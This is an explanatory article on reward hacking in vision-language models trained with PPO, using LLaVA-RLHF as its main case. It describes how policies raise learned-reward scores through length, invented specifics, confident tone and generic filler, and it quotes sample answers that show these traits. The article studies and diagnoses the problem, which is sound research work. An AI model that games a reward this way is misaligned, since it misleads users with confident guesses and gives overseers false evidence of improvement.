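# Reward hacking by vision-language models trained with PPO

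## How PPO trains a vision-language model against a learned reward

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. It can caption a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about where people are standing. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which means stating something that the image does not support. For example, it may name an object that is absent, or give the wrong colour, number or position for one that is present.

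Developers often try to reduce hallucination with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts the vision-language model so that its answers score higher. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The reward model only approximates what people want, so training can raise the score without making the answers better, for instance by making them longer or more confident. This is called reward hacking, and in a model that describes images it can leave hallucination unchanged or make it worse.

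LLaVA-RLHF is the standard worked example. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2024) presents it as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. The paper first appeared in 2023, so the model is small and weak by current standards, but the paper documents each stage of training, including the part that went wrong.

### Why supervised fine-tuning leaves hallucinations in place

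LLaVA, the starting model, joins an image encoder (CLIP) to a language model (Vicuna) through a linear layer that converts image features into inputs the language model can process. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions with reference answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. At each position in a reference answer, training raises the probability of the answer's next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

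Sun and colleagues trace hallucination to two faults in this stage. One is in the data. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's roughly 150,000 training conversations from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images, and some of the text does not match the images. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce those mismatches.

The other fault would remain even if every reference answer were correct. For example, a human annotator might easily read a café sign in a photograph as "Roly's Café" when the image encoder captures only a blur. The model cannot extract the name from its input, so it can fit the example only by producing a plausible name from little evidence. Over thousands of such examples, it learns to guess as confidently as if it could see the details. The annotator can't tell which examples have this effect, because that depends on what the encoder picks up.

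Sun and colleagues improved LLaVA's fine-tuning data by mixing 98,000 LLaVA conversations with 122,000 examples built from human annotations. The resulting model did much better on tests of visual ability, but it still failed one of their sample questions, which asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a picture where nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the new model answered that the rider was a man.

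They also used a trained reward model to remove the worst 30 to 70% of the LLaVA data before fine-tuning, but scores on their hallucination test hardly changed. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback in fine-tuning, which shows the model good answers but never marks its own bad answers as bad. They add that the reward model may have been too weak a filter, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

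### From 10,000 comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning provides the missing negative signal if there is a way to grade new answers. Sun and colleagues set aside 10,000 LLaVA conversations and sampled new final answers from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.7, so that two samples would differ. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the answers in pairs, choosing the one with fewer hallucinations or, if there was a tie, the one that was more helpful or less incorrect.

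Collecting the annotations, including trials, cost about $5,000. The 28 workers averaged about 540 annotations each, but the busiest supplied 4,006. If those figures are right, one person made more than a quarter of the annotations.

The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA except at the end. In place of a next-token prediction, a linear layer turns the network's internal representation of the last token into one number, the reward for the entire answer. Its weights start from the SFT model's. For each comparison, training minimizes

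L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the reward for the preferred answer, r⁻ is the reward for the other answer to the same image and prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the pairwise loss, and σ(r⁺ − r⁻) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice.

If two answers score 2.5 and 1.5, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is σ(1), about 73%. The probability is 50% at a gap of 0, 88% at a gap of 2, and 98% at a gap of 4. If the person chose the lower-scoring answer at a gap of 1, the loss is 1.31 instead of 0.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 2.5 has no meaning by itself.

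The reward model learns to predict preference probabilities, which flatten out as the gap between two answers' scores grows, but PPO maximizes the raw score, which does not flatten. Moving an answer from 2 points ahead of its rival to 4 points ahead adds as much reward as moving it from tied to 2 points ahead, although the first change adds 10 percentage points to the predicted preference and the second adds 38. The training signal therefore stays strong in the range where human comparisons gave the reward model little further information.

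### What PPO does with the score

The model being trained is called the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters in the two versions of LLaVA-RLHF. Both versions used a reward model with 13 billion parameters. This reward model had a larger language model than the 7-billion-parameter policy and took images at a higher resolution (336 × 336 pixels rather than 256 × 256). It matched the 13-billion-parameter policy in both respects.

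Sun and colleagues took their prompts from another 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions from the dataset A-OKVQA and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2. They kept only the opening question of each conversation, because later turns build on GPT-4's answers and could carry its hallucinations into the prompt. The multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which made up fewer than a third of the prompts, had known correct answers. For the rest, the learned score was the main guide to quality.

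Each round of training begins with the policy writing answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer. A single number for a paragraph is a coarse signal, and PPO has to turn it into an adjustment for every token. For this it uses a further network, the value model, which looks at the image, the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is the advantage. In the general formula a parameter blends short-range and long-range estimates, but with the settings Sun and colleagues chose it reduces to

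Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the reward collected from token t onwards and V(sₜ) is the prediction just before that token. Say the value model predicts 1.2 halfway through an answer and the finished answer scores 2.0. The next token then has an advantage of +0.8, and PPO makes it more likely in that context. Had the answer scored 0.5, the advantage would be −0.7 and the token would become less likely. The value model trains alongside the policy, by shrinking the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that arrive.

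This calculation can reinforce hallucinations. If an answer has four accurate sentences and one invented detail, and the reward model scores the whole answer highly, the tokens of the invented detail can receive a positive advantage like those around them. The value model could in principle correct for this by lowering its forecast once the invented detail appears. In LLaVA-RLHF, though, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so it will probably miss the same errors, at least early in training.

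PPO does not apply the advantages at full force. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and it maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 stops improving the objective once it passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping below 0.08. Clipping keeps one noisy batch from badly damaging the policy, but it does not limit how much the policy changes over training, because the ratios in each round are calculated relative to the policy from the previous round. A probability that grows by 20% per round is about six times as large after ten rounds.

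The restraint on total distance is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the SFT model throughout. The full objective is to maximize, on average over prompts and sampled answers,

r(I, x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

where I is the image, x the prompt, y the answer, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the deduction falls token by token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 where the SFT model gave it 0.1, the deduction is β × log 4, or about 0.14 at the β of 0.1 used for LLaVA-RLHF. The penalty makes every departure from the SFT model cost something, whether the departure removes a hallucination or adds one.

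PPO thus uses four networks: the policy, the frozen SFT model, the reward model and the value model. To fit all four on each GPU, Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the main weights unchanged. The project's code page, *LLaVA-RLHF*, lists the hardware as eight 80 GB A100 GPUs.

### Why a passable ranker makes a risky target

The LLaVA-RLHF reward model picked the human-preferred answer in 65% of 500 comparisons held out from training. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time, which Sun and colleagues describe as close to the model's rate.

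Comparing the reward model's 65% accuracy with the 69% agreement between annotators somewhat understates how far the model falls short. If every annotator independently picks the better answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 69% agreement implies that p is about 81%. A perfect judge would then match 81% of individual labels, which puts the reward model 16 points short instead of 4. The assumption is crude, since some pairs are near-ties and others are obvious, but the calculation shows that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on accuracy. With 500 pairs, the 65% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. It also combines pairs that people decided on hallucination with pairs they decided on helpfulness, so it doesn't measure how often the reward model catches an invented detail.

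Reward models for images have since improved, but the tests have also become harder. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.8% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a public set of 1,250 multimodal problems, the best result among the open models compared. This figure is not comparable with the 65% for LLaVA-RLHF because the two were measured on different pairs.

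Accuracy in this range is useful for ranking a fixed set of answers. A mistake means choosing the worse of two ordinary answers, and mistakes in different directions partly cancel across many pairs. But during PPO the set changes, because the policy writes new answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

Suppose 5% of the SFT model's answers end with a confident extra sentence that the reward model overrates. In a random pair of answers, the chance that exactly one has such an ending is 9.5%. Even if the reward model gets half of those pairs wrong, the flaw lowers its validation accuracy by fewer than 5 points, and nobody would identify the flaw from that figure alone. PPO then makes these endings more common because they raise the score. Even when 95% of answers have them, accuracy on the old validation pairs stays the same because neither those pairs nor the reward model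 has changed.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in general terms in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Early in training, a higher reward tends to go with better answers. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows superficial features that used to accompany quality. The survey treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

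Images add another reason to expect problems, because the reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model and has the same visual limitations. If the policy can't read the café sign clearly, the reward model likely can't either, so it may score a confident wrong name about the same as a confident right one, and both above an honest statement that the sign is hard to read. The reward model's errors are then concentrated where the policy guesses. After preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues similarly concluded that the reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. Their remedy, Fact-RLHF, extends plain RLHF by giving the reward model human-written captions or rationales and adding rule-based rewards.

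Definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. Sun and colleagues use the term when high reward-model scores do not necessarily lead to better human judgments. Wang and colleagues use it only when optimization favours outputs that score well but degrade the real objective. Here, reward hacking has the wider sense of raising the reward score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure, which is more practical for someone watching a training run. If reward climbs for hundreds of steps while the hallucination rate (for example, the share of answers with a hallucination) stays flat, the run should count as reward hacking, but the strict definition would exclude it. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Not every hallucination is a hack, since the SFT model hallucinated before any reward existed.

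### PPO and its rivals in 2026

Zang and colleagues later used a recipe similar to LLaVA-RLHF's to train a chat model, IXC-2.5-Chat, with PPO. They used the same pairwise loss and again copied the value model from the reward model. They relied less on crowdworkers because, for the comparisons they collected themselves, GPT-4o or automatic checks against known solutions mostly decided which answer was worse. Their reward model averages over all the tokens of an answer instead of using only the last one. They report gains in instruction following and open-ended conversation.

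Larger projects also kept PPO. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a PPO variant that mixes prompts scored by a reward model with prompts scored by rules. The learned reward is the probability that an answer beats a reference answer, so it cannot exceed 1, whereas a raw score has no upper limit. StepFun, another Chinese developer, trained a 10-billion-parameter model with PPO for 1,400 iterations, according to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). For 300 of those iterations, the model trained on questions with no checkable answer, and the reward came from a learned preference model. StepFun added penalties for fabricated references and unjustified certainty to counter reward hacking.

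Elsewhere, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has largely replaced PPO. It drops the value model. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO's main appeal is that it saves the memory the value model would use. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) identifies the need for four models as PPO's main burden. But GRPO requires more sampling. Seed1.5-VL's developers drew one answer per prompt when the reward model did the scoring, and GRPO cannot work with only one answer.

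By 2026, researchers working on vision-language models tend to treat GRPO as the default. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "the standard RL algorithm", and *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline to beat. *MechVQA* (2026), a test of reading mechanical drawings, compares GRPO and two related methods, GSPO and DAPO, for training its own model, but does not include PPO. Hugging Face's *TRL*, an open-source training library, lists its PPO trainer as experimental but not its GRPO trainer. The example script in the *TRL documentation* for reducing hallucination in a vision-language model instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparison pairs without a separate reward model.

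Few studies directly compare PPO and GRPO on hallucination. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each algorithm, rewarding answers that matched a reference. On questions about hallucinations that people tend to miss, accuracy was 51.94% with PPO and 51.57% with GRPO, a negligible difference. On hallucinations that people spot easily, GRPO did better, at roughly 76% against 71% for PPO. The paper does not list these last two scores, but they follow from other figures it reports. The results come from one model and one dataset, so they don't establish which algorithm is better.

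Much GRPO work on images scores answers by rule instead of with a learned reward model, so differences between its results and those of LLaVA-RLHF may come from the reward rather than the algorithm. Replacing PPO with GRPO changes how training estimates the advantage, but if the reward model stays the same, it still overrates the same answers.

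## What the policy exploits and how to recognize it

PPO trains a policy to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. In answers about images, this is likely to include length, invented specifics, a confident tone and generic content. Wang and colleagues explain that surface features like these score well because a reward model has to compress people's many reasons for preferring an answer into one number. This compression preserves features that were easy to detect and tended to accompany approval in the training data, such as verbosity or an authoritative tone. A policy can also learn to produce these features much more easily than it can learn to see an image better.

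Before training starts, a developer can check for each feature by changing only that feature in an answer, keeping the accuracy the same, and scoring both versions for the same image and question. The gap between the scores, δ, is the size of the bias.

Even a small δ matters. If training perfectly maximized the reward minus β times the KL divergence, it would multiply the odds of the feature, relative to the SFT model, by

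e^(δ/β)

with everything else about the answers equal. In the earlier example, 5% of the SFT model's answers ended with a confident extra sentence. If that sentence earns an undeserved 0.5 points, the reward model gives the longer version a 62% chance of being preferred, which looks like a mild lean. At the β of 0.1 used for LLaVA-RLHF, though, the odds grow about 148-fold, and the sentence ends up in 89% of answers. A real PPO run will not reach that optimum, so the formula shows where the pressure leads and does not forecast the result.

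### Two answers from LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues illustrate the effect of their training with two questions. The first asks where a photograph was taken. The human reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The SFT model also named the Houston airport, in eight words.

LLaVA-RLHF generated a 59-word response that placed the scene in the baggage claim area, "specifically in the lobby" of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The response also described a large sign with the airport's name and location, and cited the people, handbags and suitcases as confirmation that this is an airport.

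The reference supports only an airport in Houston, which has two large ones. It doesn't mention baggage claim, but a one-sentence reference can't include every detail, so the baggage claim area may well be visible. The name of the airport, however, looks like a guess presented as an observation. The sentence about the sign is the most troubling part because it uses the slogan as evidence for that guess, though the slogan names only the city and would fit any airport there. The final sentence argues for something nobody had questioned.

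The second question is about a motorcyclist's gender, but the image shows no rider. The SFT model answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF generated an 82-word answer stating that the image does not give enough information to determine the rider's gender and that the motorcycle is parked at the roadside. It added that the rider could be a man, a woman or a non-binary person, and that judging gender from visual cues can be inaccurate and harmful.

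Sun and colleagues present both answers as improvements, the first as more helpful and the second as less hallucinated. A traveller might welcome a fuller answer about the airport, particularly if the guess is right. In the motorcycle answer, declining to name a gender is better than inventing a man, and "parked" is a useful observation. But that answer keeps referring to a rider and never says that there isn't one, which the reference answer does in nine words. More than half of the motorcycle answer is general advice about gender that could apply to a photograph of anyone.

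These two answers contain all four features, but they don't prove reward hacking. Proving it would require their reward scores, which the paper doesn't give, and two hand-picked examples can't be used to estimate how often the features occur. The published benchmark scores for LLaVA-RLHF match those of the Fact-RLHF variant, so the answers probably come from the model trained with a length penalty and a reward model that was given captions. If so, these remedies didn't eliminate the features.

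### Length and elaboration

A reward model can learn to prefer longer or shorter answers from its comparison data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three public sets of image comparisons. It was longer in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. A reward model trained on RLHF-V will probably favour long answers, and one trained on POVID will probably favour short ones.

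Most of the evidence on how policies exploit length comes from text-only models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that reward rose strongly with length, though this may be partly because the longer answers were better. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT in text chat. According to the same paper, nobody had tested as of June 2026 whether length similarly inflates the measured quality of vision-language models.

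Sun and colleagues, who trained a vision-language model with PPO, observed that RLHF made answers more verbose and that verbose answers tended to contain more hallucinations. Plain RLHF raised the model's general quality score but not its hallucination score, which they attributed to the policy gaining reward through longer answers. Their comparison of the variants doesn't list answer lengths, so readers can't check this explanation.

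Zang and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one in their reward model's training pairs, to stop the policy from inflating its reward with long answers. When they removed the limit, scores on open-ended benchmarks rose. They attribute this to the benchmarks' judge models, which favour longer answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary. Both reports suggest that length contributes to the reward gain, but neither shows how much of the gain came from length alone.

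Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five text reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model performed at chance when choosing between the short correct answer and the wrong one, but it usually chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

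For image captioning, *CapRL* (2025) reports that existing reward models and vision-language judges can reward either verbosity or brevity. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), found that one kind of judge favoured overly short captions, while another allowed long passages only weakly related to the image.

Padding an answer with restatements of its own content tests for length bias. The padding doesn't change the answer's information or accuracy, so the score should stay the same or fall slightly. Truncation is harder to interpret because cutting a true and relevant sentence should lower the score. It works best when the removed text is repetition or a known error, as with the airport answer's closing argument that the place is an airport.

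The three-answer design that Fein and colleagues used can also be used with images. For the Houston photograph, the answers could be "an airport in Houston", a padded version of the same answer, and "an airport in Dallas". The reward model should score the Dallas answer lower equally often whether the comparison is with the short Houston answer or the padded one.

### Invented specifics

Specific details usually indicate a careful answer, so it makes sense for a reward model to score them highly. But it must check details against the image to avoid rewarding false ones. Li and colleagues investigated how much reward models use the image at all.

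Three reward models, each built from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B and trained on one of the three comparison sets, picked the preferred answer in an average of 91.4% of new pairs from the same set. Removing the images at test time lowered this by only 2.8 points. Reward models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower. Evidently, a model can settle most of these comparisons by reading the answers.

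The weakness appeared when each reward model was tested on pairs from the other two sets, where accuracy fell to 68.1%. The reward model with access to images was, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that a text-only reward model got wrong than on those the text-only model got right. Even with the images, it failed mostly where the text was misleading.

POVID shows how such a shortcut can arise. Its rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted, and the insertions often added description that the question hadn't asked for. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to penalize irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. The POVID reward model scored 100% on its own test pairs but only 47.8% on one of the other sets, slightly worse than guessing. Length explains only a little of this, because text-only accuracy fell only slightly when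 the test pairs were balanced so that preferred and rejected answers were longer equally often.

In these experiments, the researchers applied some optimization pressure without PPO by using a reward model to select the best of 64 answers to each question. With the reward model trained on RLHF-V, the selected answers scored 39.9 on MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability, compared with 43.4 without selection. The score on a hallucination test improved from 3.26 to 3.55.

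Li and colleagues reduced the reliance on text by training a text-only reward model alongside the main one. They gave each comparison the weight

L_text / (L_text + L)

where L_text is the text-only model's loss and L is the main model's. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.2 on a pair and the main model 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.8. If the text-only loss is 0.1, the weight drops to 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that need the image. Average accuracy on the other sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original set slipped from 91.4% to 90.2%.

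Before PPO, removing the image is a quick first check, but a small drop in accuracy may only mean that the test pairs are easy to judge from their text. Swapping images is more informative. Take two photographs, I₁ and I₂, that suit the same question, with correct answers y₁ and y₂, and calculate

G = [r(I₁, y₁) − r(I₁, y₂)] + [r(I₂, y₂) − r(I₂, y₁)]

If the reward model scores y₁ higher because of its wording, that preference adds to the first bracket and subtracts the same amount from the second. A reward model that ignores images therefore gets exactly zero. A test of whether the reward model checks a particular type of detail, such as a colour, a count or a place name, should use two answers that differ only in that detail.

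A separate test checks whether the reward model favors details that nobody could verify from the picture. For photographs where no airport name is legible, the test compares the scores for "an airport in Houston" and "George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston". If the second consistently scores higher, the reward model is rewarding the guess.

### Why longer answers contain more inventions

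Longer answers are more likely to contain a hallucination partly because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 12 claims has a 46% chance. The share of answers with a hallucination can therefore more than double while the share of claims that are hallucinated stays the same.

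Claims also seem to get less reliable as an answer goes on. Zheng, Qian and colleagues had three vision-language models describe 500 photographs and recorded where each object appeared in the text (*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, 2025). Hallucinated objects became more frequent towards the end.

The researchers then made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer in two ways. In one experiment they cropped each image to the central third of its area, and in another they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with fewer recognizable things to mention. The researchers conclude that length itself is not the cause. When a model runs out of things it can identify, it continues by describing what would plausibly be there.

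Long answers can become more accurate without becoming shorter. One method of suppressing hallucinations identifies objects that the model is likely to invent and makes those words less probable during generation. With this method, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while average caption length hardly changed, from 100.8 to 100.0.

To provoke hallucinations, Zheng and colleagues replaced the marker that ends an answer with "There is also", so the model had to name one more thing. A reward that favours length may have a similar effect, since it keeps the policy writing after it runs out of reliable observations. This is an inference, because none of the three models was studied before and after PPO. *CCCaption* (2026) does list both overly verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has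 brought to image captioning.

Hallucinated objects also tend to recur. When the researchers used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one of the five answers. PPO should reinforce recurring errors more easily than one-off slips, because the policy will repeatedly produce them and the reward model will repeatedly score them.

The "There is also" cue is also a convenient way to check which objects the SFT model tends to invent for a given image. The reward model can then score the answer with and without each of those objects.

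### Confident tone

The clearest evidence that PPO rewards confidence comes from text-only models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when it had a high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they had without the scores.

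The same bias appeared in the trained policies. A Llama 3 model asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 gave a wide spread of ratings before PPO and mostly high ones afterwards. In later experiments, ordinary PPO generally made answers more accurate but made stated confidence match accuracy less closely.

People rarely give a confidence score when they write, so wording matters more in practice. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a text reward model gave plain statements an average of 4.03, statements with phrases that strengthen certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. In the human comparison data, strengthening phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. The annotators disliked hedging but did not particularly favor emphasis. A plain statement where a hedge belongs, such as an unhedged name for the Houston airport, is therefore a likelier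 sign of overconfidence than a word like "certainly".

The bias persists in newer reward models. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers, all five reward models they tested scored the same wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Two remedies worked on text. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. If h is the representation of an answer and p is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the corrected representation is

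h − (pᵀh)p

After the correction, the reward models preferred direct wording on questions where they could pick the right answer and hedged wording where they could not. Leng and colleagues instead trained their reward model further to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO with this reward model reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

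None of these experiments used images. The problem may well be worse with images, since the reward model shares the policy's visual limits. StepFun's penalty for unjustified certainty suggests that the company took the risk seriously. A length penalty could also make the problem worse by discouraging hedges, which take up tokens.

LLaVA-RLHF, by contrast, was far from overconfident about the motorcycle. Sun and colleagues had told their annotators that an honest assistant should express its uncertainty, and the reward model may have learned to reward this too. The direction of this bias needs to be measured for each reward model, as it does for length.

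A good test uses pictures of shop signs, some sharp and some too blurred to read. For each picture, the tester has the reward model score the shop's name written as a flat statement and again with a hedge, then subtracts the second score from the first. The difference should be positive for sharp signs and negative for blurred ones. If it is about the same for both, the score depends on tone and not on whether the sign is legible.

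### Generic content

A sentence that would fit almost any picture is unlikely to contradict the one being described. Such sentences are safe when annotators check for hallucinations first and consider helpfulness only to break ties, as they did for LLaVA-RLHF.

An example that Sun and colleagues gave their annotators shows how this might mislead a reward model. The question is how a cat benefits from where it is sleeping. One answer describes the cat on a black couch with its paws tucked under its chest. The other says the couch is cosy and cats like snug, warm places, such as those in the wild or in their mother's womb.

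According to the accompanying explanation, the first answer is wrong because the paws are in front of the chest, and the second is factual. The label above the explanation marks the first answer as the less hallucinated, presumably by mistake, since the second is preferred in a figure in the same paper. The second answer is probably better for that question. But from many such pairs, a reward model could wrongly learn to prefer general remarks about cats over descriptions of the cat in the image.

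Generic content consists of comments on the atmosphere, unrequested advice, or disclaimers. Unlike padding, it may add something new to the answer, but it gives no information about the image. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their hallucination test, where short or evasive answers can score well.

One test for this bias is to add a stock sentence, such as "The overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", to answers about many different images. The average score should not rise. A stricter version replaces a true, specific sentence with a stock sentence of the same length, which should lower the reward. The literature discussed here includes no such experiments on reward models for PPO-trained vision-language models, so the case for this bias rests on reasoning, examples like the motorcycle answer, and studies of captions.

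### Where long captions go wrong

The most detailed of those studies, *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examined detailed captions that six models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families wrote for 198 images. One language model broke a dense human description of each image into small visual claims. A second checked whether the generated caption supported, contradicted or omitted each claim, and quoted the relevant passage.

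The researchers divided each caption into quarters by sentence. A sentence counted as supported if it matched at least one claim from the human description, as contradicted if it conflicted with claims and matched none, and as generic if it did neither. Sentences that related to more claims, or to claims about fine visual detail, carried more weight. The table gives the average of the six models' results. The last column leaves out generic sentences.

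| Quarter of caption | Supported | Contradicted | Generic | Contradicted, as a share of non-generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% | 37% | 10% | 41% |
| Second | 45% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| Third | 43% | 47% | 10% | 52% |
| Fourth | 33% | 39% | 28% | 54% |

Captions typically open with large, obvious things. In the middle, the models describe finer attributes, smaller objects and spatial relations, and they get more of them wrong. The share of contradicted sentences was on average 10.1 percentage points higher in the two middle quarters than in the first, ranging from 6.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 21.6 for LLaVA-1.5. In the last quarter, the share of generic sentences was on average 17.8 points higher than in the first, ranging from 9.0 to 38.0 points. LLaVA-1.5 was again the worst, with 52% generic sentences and 15% supported ones in the last quarter.

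Hu and colleagues stress that three of the six models had a lower contradicted share at the end of a caption than in the opening, so the end is not simply the most hallucinated part. This seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that hallucinated objects are concentrated late in captions. The last column of the table largely resolves the conflict. Generic sentences lower the contradicted share because they add to the total but contain nothing that could be wrong. Among sentences with checkable content, the contradicted share was higher at the end than at the start in all six models. A policy can therefore lower its hallucination rate per sentence just by adding filler.

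Two checks mostly supported the labels. In the first, two volunteers compared 150 sentences labeled "contradicted" with the images and confirmed a real conflict in 139. Of the rest, three were correct statements that clashed with the human description, and eight were ambiguous. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal circle but did not know which system had written which text. The second check addressed the possibility that a sentence labeled "generic" could be a correct detail that the human writer had left out. In a sample of about 100 such sentences from the ends of Qwen3-VL-4B's captions, 88% were filler and only 8% were correct details the writer had omitted.

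The rule for mixed sentences probably makes the captions look better than they are, because a sentence with one correct detail and one wrong detail counts as supported. When put through the same process, the human descriptions showed almost no contradictions and no rise in generic content. That comparison is weak evidence, since the claims came from those descriptions.

One photograph in the study shows an old *Cruis'n World* arcade machine beside a change machine. Qwen3-VL-4B gets the title right, but it describes a dragon that isn't in the artwork, misreads the amount on the change machine, and ends with remarks about nostalgia and a "retro atmosphere". The CapRL captioner, trained with reinforcement learning, misreads the title as "Crashin' World" and then suggests that the game is a version of *Crash Bandicoot*. The second error builds on the first, much as in the Houston answer.

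The paper's own captioner, trained with GRPO on claim-based rewards, does better, but its caption ends with the claim that all the visible text is "legible and transcribed as shown". This is another generic, confident sentence that a reader might mistake for a sign of care, and the text before it still contains a doubtful reading of the artwork.

The study did not compare models before and after PPO. The closest comparison is between Qwen3-VL-4B and the CapRL captioner, which was built on that model using reinforcement learning. CapRL's reward measures how well another model can answer questions from the caption alone. On the main set of images, CapRL's captions averaged 475 tokens, against 257 for the original model. With all sentences weighted equally, CapRL's captions had a smaller share of generic sentences at the end (32% against 41%) but a larger excess of contradicted sentences in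 the middle (12.5 points against 9.6), where the captions give their finest detail.

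## Measuring hallucination separately from reward

Filler alone can lower a caption's hallucination rate, so a measure of hallucination can mislead, just as a reward model can, unless its user knows what it counts. The usual measures are two tests judged by GPT-4, a count of invented objects in captions, yes-or-no questions about objects, and blind human comparisons. Researchers have applied all of them to LLaVA-RLHF, and the results range from a large improvement to none.

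### LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues relied mainly on two tests graded by GPT-4. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers to about 100 questions alongside reference answers written by text-only GPT-4. The score is relative to the reference answers, so it can exceed 100. It measures helpfulness and general quality, and an invented detail lowers it only if GPT-4 notices it.

MMHal-Bench targets hallucination. Its 96 questions cover eight types, including counts, positions and objects that aren't in the picture, and Sun and colleagues chose questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. The judge is again a version of GPT-4 that cannot see images. It gets a list of objects in the image, a human-written answer and the model's answer, and picks a rating from this scale:

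| | Not informative | Somewhat informative | Very informative | Very informative, with good analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| No hallucination | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The test produces two figures: the average rating (the score) and the share of answers with a hallucination (the rate).

To compare training methods, Sun and colleagues trained several versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy from the same SFT model. MMBench, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of visual ability.

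| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |
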